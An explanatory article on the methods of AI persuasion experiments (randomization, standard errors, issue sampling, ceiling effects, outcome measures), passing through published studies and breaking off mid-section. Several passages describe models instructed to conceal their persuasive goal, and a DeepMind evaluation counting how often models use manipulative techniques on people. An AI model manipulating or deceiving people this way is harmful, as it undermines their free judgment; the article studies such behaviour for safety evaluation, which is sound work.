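# How experiments measure the persuasiveness of AI, and whether their results hold outside the survey

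## What a persuasion experiment is and what it can show

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or conversation changes people's opinions. In AI research, the message usually comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assign participants either to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position or to do something else, then compare the two groups' opinions. Political scientists have long used the same design to study campaign advertisements and doorstep canvassing.

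Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional attempt to influence someone's mental state by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom to resist. This definition excludes threats and unintended influence. The mental state that researchers usually try to measure is an attitude, a person's evaluation of something such as a policy, a candidate or a product.

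One common model treats an attitude as a weighted sum of narrower judgments:

Attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is in one respect, and each w is how much that respect matters to them, with the weights adding up to 1. Druckman's example is a new housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. Suppose the person scores it +4 on the economy and −2 on the environment and cares about both equally. Their attitude is then 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, mildly in favor. If a chatbot convinces them that the environment deserves three quarters of the weight, the sum falls to −0.5, even though neither score has changed. A persuader can therefore change people's attitudes to a policy by changing what they believe about it or how much each respect matters to them, and researchers can't tell which happened from a single rating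 of the policy.

Researchers cannot observe attitudes directly, so they infer them from answers to survey questions. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put together an answer when asked, drawing mostly on the ideas that are most salient to them at that moment. On this view, a rating given a minute after a conversation with a chatbot is partly a result of the chatbot's arguments still being fresh in the person's mind.

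### Why chance decides who talks to the chatbot

If people who have discussed immigration with a chatbot hold different views from people who have not, that is weak evidence that the chatbot persuaded them. People who choose to have such a conversation probably differ from the rest in age, education and interest in politics, and any of these could explain the difference in views. If researchers instead ask the same people before and after a conversation, their answers might have changed without it, for instance because answering the question once made them think about it.

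To measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, a researcher needs to know how the people who had it would have answered without it. Nobody can observe this, but random assignment lets the researcher estimate it for a group. If a computer randomly decides who has the conversation, the two groups will be similar on average in everything that existed before the assignment, including traits the researcher never thought to measure. The average answer in the group that didn't have the conversation can then serve as an estimate of how the other group would have answered without it.

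The treatment is the condition whose effect researchers want to measure, here the persuasive conversation, and the control is the condition they compare it with. The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcome between people assigned to the treatment and people assigned to the control. This includes people who got bored and left the persuasive chat early, because if researchers dropped them, the groups would no longer be random.

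The persuasive effect is an average, so it doesn't show how much the effect varied from person to person. An effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that a few people moved a long way and most didn't move. Some may even have moved in the opposite direction.

### One study from the participant's side

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments of this kind so far. The researchers came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The studies covered 19 language models and 707 stances on British political issues. The models ranged from one small enough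 to run on a laptop to the most advanced systems of May 2025, which developers have since replaced.

Participants were UK adults who had signed up with Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The consent form mentioned that they might talk with an AI model. Before the main study, each person had to write a few sentences about the one thing they would change about the world, and a language model screened out incoherent replies. Participants then gave their age, gender, education, party and general political leaning.

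Next, the survey software picked an issue at random and showed a stance on it. One stance was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. The participant answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the scoring of the "bad idea" question so a high number always meant agreement with the stance. The participant also explained the rating in their own words.

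The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different conditions. Most had a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of the stance, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed. The researchers also instructed the model to open with a greeting and not to reveal its goal. They randomly assigned which model each person talked to and which of eight approaches it used, such as storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or facts and evidence. A smaller share of participants went into the control group. Nearly all of them also chatted with an AI, but about a non-political topic (dogs, cats, working from home, or the merits of printed books). In the first study, some of the control group read a short non-political text instead. The researchers also gave some participants a written persuasive message in place of a conversation.

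The conversation could last up to ten turns. Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after the second turn, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again, explained any change, rated the conversation and read an explanation of what the study was about. In the first study, the researchers contacted participants again a month later.

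### How the researchers calculated the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues subtracted the control group's average rating after the conversation from the treatment group's. They estimated this difference with a regression, a statistical method that let them adjust for each participant's starting opinion. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise and corrects for small chance differences between the groups' starting opinions.

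The average effect across the persuasive conditions was about 9.4 percentage points on the 0–100 scale. If the control group's average rating was 50, the treatment group's would be about 59.4. The effect is a difference between average ratings, so it does not mean that 9.4% of participants changed sides.

The same logic applies when comparing two versions of a treatment. Models told to lead with facts and evidence moved ratings by 10.6 percentage points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they could attribute the 2.3-point gap to the instructions rather than to one set having reached more open-minded people.

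Every such number is an estimate from one group of participants. The standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

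A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 percentage points on the scale, with an SE of 0.43 and a 95% confidence interval from 11.0 to 12.6. There is little doubt that it moved the ratings, or about roughly how far. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had an effect of 1.2 points, with an SE of 0.64 and an interval from just below 0 to 2.5. It may have persuaded people slightly or not at all, but the data rule out an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

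The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the questions were misleading, or if participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the interval could be very narrow and still be centered on the wrong number.

### An invented example

In a simplified, hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 adults and randomly assign 1,000 to talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy and 1,000 to have a neutral chat about something else. Everyone rates the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support) before and after the conversation.

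| | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Average rating before | 50 | 50 | 0 points |
| Average rating after | 58 | 51 | 7 points |
| Support the policy afterwards | 56% | 48% | 8 percentage points |

The average rating rose by 8 points among people who talked with the persuasive chatbot. The persuasive effect is smaller than that, because the control group's average rose by 1 point without any persuasion. The effect is the difference between the two final averages, 58 − 51 = 7 points. Subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's change gives the same answer, 8 − 1 = 7, because both groups started at the same average. In a real study the starting averages would differ a little, so the two calculations would give slightly different answers.

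The bottom row shows the same experiment measured by the share of people who support the policy. Afterwards, 56% of the treatment group and 48% of the control group support it, a difference of 8 percentage points. This is a net difference, so some people may have started supporting the policy while a smaller number stopped. It is close to the 7-point shift in ratings only because of the numbers chosen for the example. The same shift in ratings would produce a larger difference in support if many people had started just short of supporting the policy, and a smaller one if few had.

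The ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 30, which is the typical spread of answers around their average. On a 0–100 scale with an average near 50, that is a wide spread, with plenty of people firmly for the policy and plenty firmly against. An average shift of 7 points is small beside these differences between people. The SD also determines how precise the estimate is. For a simple comparison of the ratings after the chat,

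SE = √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000) ≈ 1.34 points

and the 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 1.34, or from about 4.4 to 9.6 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for such a result, but the experiment cannot tell an effect of 5 points from one of 9.

The last number in the example, 0.8, is the correlation between people's first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the second at all. At 0.8, most people who rated the policy highly before the chat still did afterwards, whichever group they were in.

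### From the survey to the world

In both the invented experiment and the real one, researchers paid people to have the conversation. When researchers pay or require participants to attend to the persuasive material, the design is called forced exposure. It is an efficient way to find out how a conversation affects someone who has it, but it doesn't show how many people would have it if nobody paid them.

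Zaller's book distinguishes reception, which means encountering a message and taking it in, from acceptance, which means being moved by it. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides by Magazinnik from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reproduces the axioms behind this model. The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Together, the axioms imply that the people who are easiest to reach with a political message are often well equipped to reject it. Forced exposure removes this problem for persuaders by bringing the message to people who would never have looked for it.

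Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that research on AI persuasion has concentrated on acceptance and neglected reception. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of a little under 1%. At that rate, the invented example's effect of 7 points among people who have the conversation becomes an average of about 0.06 points across everyone who sees the advertisement. Even this assumes that the few who respond are as easy to persuade as paid participants. The rate comes from one small campaign and would differ for a chatbot that people already use every day, but in any setting the effect among people who have the conversation must be multiplied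 by the share who have it.

Any result of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the researchers measured the effect correctly for the study's own participants in its own setting, which is called internal validity. The 7-point estimate in the example would be wrong if annoyed participants had quit the persuasive chat more often than the neutral one, or if people had guessed the purpose of the study and raised their ratings to please the researchers.

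Druckman describes external validity as confidence that a relationship holds across different actors, treatments, outcomes and settings. In the example, these would be people other than the 2,000 who signed up, a different policy or chatbot, a vote instead of a rating, and an unpaid conversation. Changing the outcome alone can matter a great deal. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still considered the core of his model sound, but he pointed to evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys and then give those positions little weight when they vote. On the setting, Hackenburg and colleagues write that it is unclear how far people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

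## Choosing the issues and leaving room for opinions to move

A researcher building such an experiment first picks an issue, such as the minimum wage, and a stance for the AI to argue, such as raising the wage to $15 an hour. This choice can matter more than which AI model does the arguing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which four models argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the US minimum wage should not rise. On average, the models increased the share of people on the chatbot's side by 20.3 percentage points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The best and worst models were about 4 points apart on either issue.

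The gap between the issues is hard to interpret because the chatbots took the liberal side on tuition and the conservative side on the minimum wage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the issue from the effect of the argument's political direction.

### What makes opinions on an issue easy to move

On Zaller's account, people put together an answer from whatever ideas are salient to them. Someone who has never thought about an issue has little to draw on except what the chatbot just told them, while someone who has followed it for years has heard most of the arguments and knows some replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared AI with human persuaders ranging from ordinary survey-takers to champion debaters. The AI's advantage was 7.0 percentage points on the 0–100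 scale for people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge about the issue, and 5.4 points for people at the 75th.

Partisan attachment probably matters too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots discuss candidates in national elections and, separately, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They report large effects on views of the ballot measure. Most voters know which presidential candidate their party supports, but few have a party position on psychedelics to guide them. However, this result comes from only one ballot measure in one state, with about 500 participants, compared with more than 5,800 for the candidates, according to Argyle (2025) in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

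Issues also differ in whether they depend on facts or values. In the weighted sum from the previous section, evidence about whether a housing development would create jobs can change a person's score for its economic effects, but it can't settle how much the economy should count against the environment. Most policy questions involve both facts and values. Some experiments instead target a misconception, as *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) does. The chatbot in such a study argues for the accurate position, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with a weaker case.

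### One issue or many

An experiment on the minimum wage only measures persuasion about the minimum wage, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about political persuasion in general. Psychologists call the remedy stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of the kind of thing being studied. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes contradictory studies about whether jurors believe child witnesses. Each study had shown people a video of a child or an adult reading the same testimony, but most used only one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, which suggests that the studies with one child and one adult had measured differences between those two people rather than the effect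 of age.

Wells and Windschitl argue that a study using one example to represent each category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part. They distinguish this from a study in which every condition uses the same example. If the treatment and control groups both rate the minimum wage, the comparison between them is sound, and the only doubt is whether the result holds for other issues. But if a researcher compares one factual issue with one moral issue and concludes that facts are easier to argue about, that conclusion may be wrong because the two issues differ in many other ways. The same problem arises when a study compares AI with humans using one message written by each.

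A whole literature can share this weakness. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists published many studies of the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of these studies used the same set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative, according to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015).

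A formula shows why recruiting more people doesn't help. Suppose a researcher picks J issues at random from a large set, randomly gives each participant one of them, and wants to estimate the average persuasive effect across the whole set. If half of the N participants are in the treatment group, then

Variance of the estimate = τ²/J + 4σ²/N

Here σ is the SD of people's ratings, and τ is the SD of the true persuasive effect across issues. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The first term comes from having a limited number of issues and doesn't depend on N. The second comes from having a limited number of participants, and it shrinks as N grows.

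The invented example in the previous section had 2,000 participants and an SD of 30, so the second term is 1.8. Its square root is 1.34 points, the SE calculated there. If the true effect varies across issues with an SD of 4 points, the SE for the average issue is as follows.

| Number of issues | SE with 2,000 participants | SE with 20,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.22 points | 4.02 points |
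| 20 | 1.61 points | 0.99 points |
| 100 | 1.40 points | 0.58 points |

With only one issue, recruiting ten times as many participants barely improves the estimate for the average policy. Going from one issue to 20 cuts the standard error by more than half with the same number of participants. The example's effect of 7 points had a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 9.6, which is correct for the one policy that people discussed. For the average policy, the interval should run from about −1.3 to 15.3. A researcher with only one issue can't calculate this wider interval, because it depends on how much effects vary between issues.

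Using many issues makes the estimate for each one imprecise. If 2,000 people are spread over 100 issues, each issue gets 20 people and its estimate has a standard error of more than 13 points. But the estimate of the average effect across issues loses little precision, with a standard error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.34 points if all 2,000 people were asked about a single policy.

### What it means to treat issues as random

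Researchers who use several issues also have to decide how to analyze them. They can treat the issues as fixed, so the result applies only to those issues, or they can use random effects, which treat the issues as a sample from a wider set. A random-effects model estimates the average effect across the wider set and how much the effect varies within it, and its confidence interval is wider to reflect the issues that nobody tested. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers can use random effects even if they didn't pick the issues at random, as long as they could have used others and want the conclusion to cover those too. However, the model can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of issues.

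In a second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had chatbots argue both for and against each of two policies, then pooled the results with a random-effects model. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 16.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. On immigration the effect was similar, at 19.3 points, but the standard error was 12.1 because the effects of arguing for and against were far apart. Across all four combinations of issue and stance, the effect was 18.7 points, with a standard error of 5.1. These standard errors are themselves rough, because even four combinations are very few for estimating how much effects vary.

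To let the persuasive effect vary by issue, a model needs random slopes, but "random effects" in a methods section may mean only random intercepts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. Their main model included random intercepts for issue, which allow some petitions to be more popular than others in the treatment and control groups alike. The researchers also repeated their analysis leaving out one issue at a time. This is a good check that no single petition is responsible for the result, but it can't show what would happen with a petition outside the set.

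The expert-persuader study treated its ten issues as fixed. The debaters had voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, so the issues were not typical. The AI beat the human persuaders on all ten, by between 3.0 and 9.6 percentage points on the scale. Some of that variation is due to chance, since each figure comes from only part of the data, but the AI's advantage clearly didn't depend on any single issue.

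Hackenburg and colleagues used 697 stances for most of the conversations in the *Levers* study. They collected 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people, which left 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 new stances across 15 policy areas, half of them liberal and half conservative. The researchers then removed unclear and awkward stances by hand. They used ten more stances only in the first conversations of the first study, which brings the total to 707.

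With that many issues, the τ²/J term is almost zero. If effects varied across issues with an SD of 4 points, that variation would contribute an SE of only 0.15 points with 697 issues. The issues are still not a random sample of what people argue about in Britain. Every stance counts equally, however rarely people discuss it, so the average may lean toward issues on which opinions are easy to move.

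### When the scale runs out

Someone who already rates a policy 100 out of 100 can't move any higher, however good the chatbot's arguments are. A ceiling effect occurs when the measured effect is small because many participants started near the top of the scale. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, when the AI argues against something people already reject.

Suppose a chatbot would raise anyone's rating by 10 points if the scale didn't stop at 100. It talks to four people who start at 50, 85, 95 and 100, and they end at 60, 95, 100 and 100. The average shift is 6.25 points, and strong supporters seem harder to persuade.

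A ceiling also hides differences between persuaders. If one persuader would move people by 14 points on a 100-point scale and another by 7, the gap between them is 7 points among people who start at 50. Among people who start at 95, both can move people by only 5 points, so the gap is zero.

One of the main results of the expert-persuader study is that the AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who agreed less with the stance beforehand. The advantage was 8.7 percentage points on the scale for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. The researchers say this may partly reflect less room for change among people who already agreed. Supporters may also really respond differently, because they have probably heard the best arguments for their side and the extra facts that the AI supplies may add little to what they believe.

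The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the ceiling explains the AI's smaller advantage among supporters, but a study could test this. The simplest test is to look only at people who started in the middle of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 has 40 points of room, which is enough for all but the largest shifts, so if the AI's advantage is already smaller at 60 than at 40, the ceiling is probably not the main reason. Researchers can also check how many supporters end at exactly 100, since a ceiling should leave many of them there.

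A stronger test is to randomize the direction of the argument. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, a summary on a science news site, reports that Lin and colleagues randomly matched voters with a bot that supported either their own candidate or the opponent. The bots strengthened existing preferences but appeared to be more effective with people who initially opposed the bot's candidate. Across all voters, this result has the same ambiguity, because committed voters have more room to move away from their candidate than toward them. Voters with mild preferences are more informative because they have plenty of room to move both ways. If arguing against their view still moves them further than arguing for it, the limits of the scale can't be the reason.

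### Ways of making room

Researchers can avoid ceilings in several ways, but most of them change what the result applies to. For the ten stances in their first conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support. This keeps the participants representative but leaves out very popular and very unpopular policies. This approach also works less well on a polarized issue, where average support of 50 can mean that half the participants are near 0 and half near 100.

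Another option is to recruit only people who disagree with the stance. In the *Levers* study, the average effect was 9.4 percentage points on the scale among everyone and 15.2 among initial opponents. Because of this gap, comparing one study's opponents with another study's general public can make the first AI seem much more persuasive even if it isn't. Screening is also expensive, because if 40% of people oppose a policy, the researcher has to survey 250 people to find 100 opponents. The control group has to pass the same screen, since people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them.

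A researcher can also keep supporters in the study by having the AI argue against whatever each person already thinks, as Chen, Kalla and Le did in their second experiment. Everyone then has room to move, but the side the AI argues depends on the person's initial view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 percentage points when it argued for the policies and 11.8 when it argued against them. The models may be better at making liberal arguments, or the people who opposed these policies may have been easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues also say that the gap could come from who signs up for surveys or from the two issues they chose. Their initial question did not allow neutral answers, so some people counted as opponents or supporters may have had no real opinion, and such people are probably the easiest to move.

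The average effect from this design also doesn't predict how public opinion would change. If a chatbot converts a fifth of supporters and a fifth of opponents, the study will report an effect of 20 percentage points, but in a population that started evenly divided, the share supporting the policy would stay the same.

Choosing obscure issues also leaves room for opinions to move, because few people start with strong views on them. This is a reasonable way to test whether one model is more persuasive than another, since larger effects are easier to tell apart. But the results are a poor guide to an election campaign, where people have heard about the candidates for months and the other side responds.

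Using a longer response scale is the smallest change that gives opinions more room to move. A person who would choose "strongly agree" on a five-point scale might choose 88 on a scale from 0 to 100, and could then move to 95. Averaging several questions also helps, because fewer people give the highest answer to all of them. But some people will still start at 100, and the only way to see them move is to ask about a stronger proposal, such as a minimum wage of $20 instead of $15, which means the estimate is for a different policy.

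## Choosing what to measure: ratings, attitudes or actions

After a chatbot has argued for a higher minimum wage, a researcher can ask people to rate how convincing it was, ask what they now think of the policy, or offer them a petition to sign. Ratings are the easiest of these to collect, but they are a poor guide to which message changes more minds. Actions are usually the hardest to collect, and researchers still disagree about how well attitudes predict them.

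### Ratings of persuasiveness

Perceived message effectiveness is how persuasive people say a message is, as opposed to how much it changes their opinions. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how convincing a message is or to rank several messages. Campaigns have long used these ratings to choose between drafts of an advertisement.

In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed studies that had both ratings and measured effects for the same messages. In 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one 58% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the two rankings was practically zero (−0.05).

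Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages*, had found an average correlation of 0.41 and concluded that ratings were useful. The two results are compatible because 0.41 is a correlation across people and −0.05 is a correlation across messages. In this invented example, two messages each go to some receptive people and some resistant people.

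| | Average rating of the message (0–100) | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people, message A | 80 | 10 points |
| Receptive people, message B | 75 | 12 points |
| Resistant people, message A | 40 | 2 points |
| Resistant people, message B | 35 | 4 points |

Across the four rows, the correlation between rating and shift is 0.93, because receptive people liked both messages more and shifted more. But if each message reaches equal numbers of both kinds of people, message A has a higher average rating than message B (60 against 55) and a smaller average effect (6 points against 8), so a campaign that relied on the ratings would pick the less persuasive message.

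A high rating may depend more on the person than on the message. A smoker who already plans to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and will also be more likely to quit, even if the advertisement has no effect.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports tests of public health messages from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In pretests, people rated several new messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in experiments, and none consistently raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines more than a standard message did.

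In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers accounted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced practitioners did no better than the rest.

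There may be little difference to predict. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. On average, these choices made only small differences. Someone who can't tell which of two competent advertisements works better might still notice that a very small language model argues worse than a leading one.

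Forecasts also did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to predict the effects of seven messages about masks. Their predictions correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. Seven messages on one topic are much weaker evidence than 172 messages on 21 issues.

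### What AI developers measure

In their 2025 paper on persuasion risks, Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying on ratings. They say the company classified political persuasion as a "medium risk" for its o1 model, released in 2024, based mainly on how persuasive raters found the model's messages. They argue that such an evaluation could greatly overstate or understate the real risk. They contrast it with an Anthropic study that asked people how much they supported a claim before and after reading an argument for it, though they found other problems with that study's design.

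Ratings are still useful for screening messages. One person can rate a dozen messages in a few minutes, while a persuasion experiment needs a separate group of people for each message, and those groups must be large if the messages have similar effects. A developer with hundreds of drafts or prompts can reasonably use ratings to discard those that are confusing, offensive or off the subject. But the highest-rated of the remaining messages may not be the most persuasive, and a rating is not an estimate of how far opinions would move.

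Google DeepMind now measures changes in people's opinions and willingness to act. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited through Prolific. Some talked with a model instructed to change their view, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The company compared how far their opinions moved on a numerical scale and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro had larger effects than the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, Google DeepMind described such studies as the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation.

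The company also used a simple simulated audience, with a second chatbot playing the user. It used these conversations only to count how often the model used manipulative techniques, because a simulated user can't show whether the techniques work on people. Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

A larger study from the same company shows that how often a model attempts manipulation can be a poor guide to how much it changes people's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal of changing the person's view,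 but the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs. The model also used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation.

Other automated methods measure different things, even when their names sound alike.

- *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) has a language model score each message from 0 to 100 for how much it tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds.
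- *SAD* (2026) trains a model to predict how many "likes" an argument will get. The model's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the votes that people gave arguments on an online debate forum.
- *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) gives a model a reader's initial agreement with a claim, on a scale from 1 to 7, and asks it to guess the reader's agreement after reading an argument.

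Only the last of these tries to predict a change of opinion. Likes are closer to ratings, because people can upvote an argument they already agreed with. To show that a simulated audience can replace a real one, researchers would have to compare its predicted shifts with measured shifts across many messages. As with human ratings, it would not be enough to show that the model can predict which people are easier to persuade.

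### One question or several

Asking people about the policy itself avoids these problems, but a single answer is a noisy measure of an attitude. People misread questions, click carelessly or happen to think of one consideration instead of another. Averaging the answers to several questions cancels out some of these errors.

The invented experiment in the first section had ratings with an SD of 30, which is a variance of 900. Suppose 600 of this comes from real differences between people and 300 from errors in their answers. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, averaging k questions about the same attitude gives

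Variance of the average = 600 + 300/k

With three questions, the variance falls to 700 and the standard error of the effect falls from 1.34 points to 1.18. The researcher would need 29% more participants to get the same precision with a single question.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the questions share. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so three statements in favor of a policy would overstate their support three times. One remedy is to word some of the statements in the opposite direction, as Chen and colleagues did in an experiment on immigration. Participants indicated on a five-point scale whether they agreed with three statements, and the researchers reversed the scores for the second and third before averaging them:

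- "Illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition at state colleges."
- Illegal immigrants should not be allowed to get government help to pay for college.
- It would be wrong for the government to give them the same college benefits as citizens.

The chatbot raised this index by 0.363 scale points (SE 0.027), about 13 times the standard error. For the individual statements, which the researchers recoded as support or no support, the effects were between 7 and 12 times their standard errors. Some of this difference comes from the recoding, which discards information, and the rest from averaging.

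### When the question repeats the argument

An index can also show whether the effect depends on how the statements are worded. The chatbot had argued for the first statement in almost the same words. Other participants watched a video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. This is how much each treatment raised the share of people giving the pro-immigrant answer.

| Statement | Chatbot | Video |
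|---|---|---|
| Eligible for in-state tuition | 15.5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |
| No government help to pay for college (reversed) | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Wrong to give the same benefits as citizens (reversed) | 12.0 | 11.4 |

A study using only the tuition statement would have reported an effect more than 50% larger than one using only the statement about government help. People may have changed their minds more about tuition than about other benefits, which would make sense after an argument about tuition. They may also have repeated a statement they had just heard. The reversed wording of the other two statements could matter too. The data can't separate these explanations, but the effects on the statements were in the same order five weeks later, when people had less reason to repeat the chatbot's phrasing.

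The problem is worse if the question is about one of the chatbot's supporting arguments. Suppose a chatbot says that a higher minimum wage would reduce staff turnover, and the survey then asks whether it would. Many people will say yes, since they have just read evidence for it. But their attitude to the policy may hardly change if they don't care much about staff turnover.

Readers can check whether the outcome questions repeat the AI's argument by comparing them with the instructions given to the AI. If the effect is large on a question that paraphrases the argument but much smaller on a differently worded question about the same policy, that suggests the effect is narrower than the headline result implies.

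### Scales and cutoffs

A slider from 0 to 100 is much more precise than a five-point scale for a single person, but only slightly more precise for a group's average. Someone who moves from 60 to 66 on the slider may give the same answer both times on a five-point scale. Spread over a range from 0 to 100, the answers on a five-point scale are 25 points apart, so rounding to the nearest answer adds an error with an SD of about 25/√12 = 7.2 points. Combined with the SD of 30 in the invented example, this raises the SE from 1.34 points to only 1.38. The increase is even smaller with a seven-point scale.

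The size of a reported effect also depends on the scale. A shift of 0.363 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 9% of the range, or roughly 9 points on a 100-point slider. That is similar to the average effect of 9.4 points in the *Levers* study, although the similarity is probably not obvious from the raw figures.

Researchers should also measure agreement separately from confidence. "How much do you support a $15 minimum wage?" measures an attitude, while "How confident are you that it would raise unemployment?" measures how likely a person thinks a factual claim is. A chatbot could lower someone's confidence in that claim from 90% to 60% without changing their position on the wage. The person would still think unemployment would probably rise, so a yes-or-no question about unemployment would miss the change.

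Turning a scale into yes or no makes results easier to understand, because "12% more people support the policy" means more to most readers than a shift of 0.4 scale points. But it leaves out any movement that doesn't cross the cutoff. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertisements on three issues. On the five-point scale, the advertisements were more persuasive by 0.059 points, which is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.018). When they counted only whether people supported the policy, the gap was 0.1 percentage points and far from significant. The difference was small on both measures, since 0.059 points is about 1.5% of the length of the scale. Still, a researcher who chose the outcome after seeing the results could have reported either that the advertisements were more persuasive or that there was no significant difference.

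Akbulut and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 but turned the answers into two yes-or-no outcomes. For people who were neutral or already on the AI's side, they recorded whether the belief became stronger. For everyone else, they recorded whether the belief crossed the midpoint to the AI's side. An opponent who moves from 5 to 45 therefore counts as unchanged, and one who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a success. This is a reasonable way to count people who change sides but a poor measure of how far opinions moved.

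### Getting people to act

The main evidence about actions comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. It reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions by British organizations, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales, then talked with a leading AI model for about seven minutes on average. The control group talked with the model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

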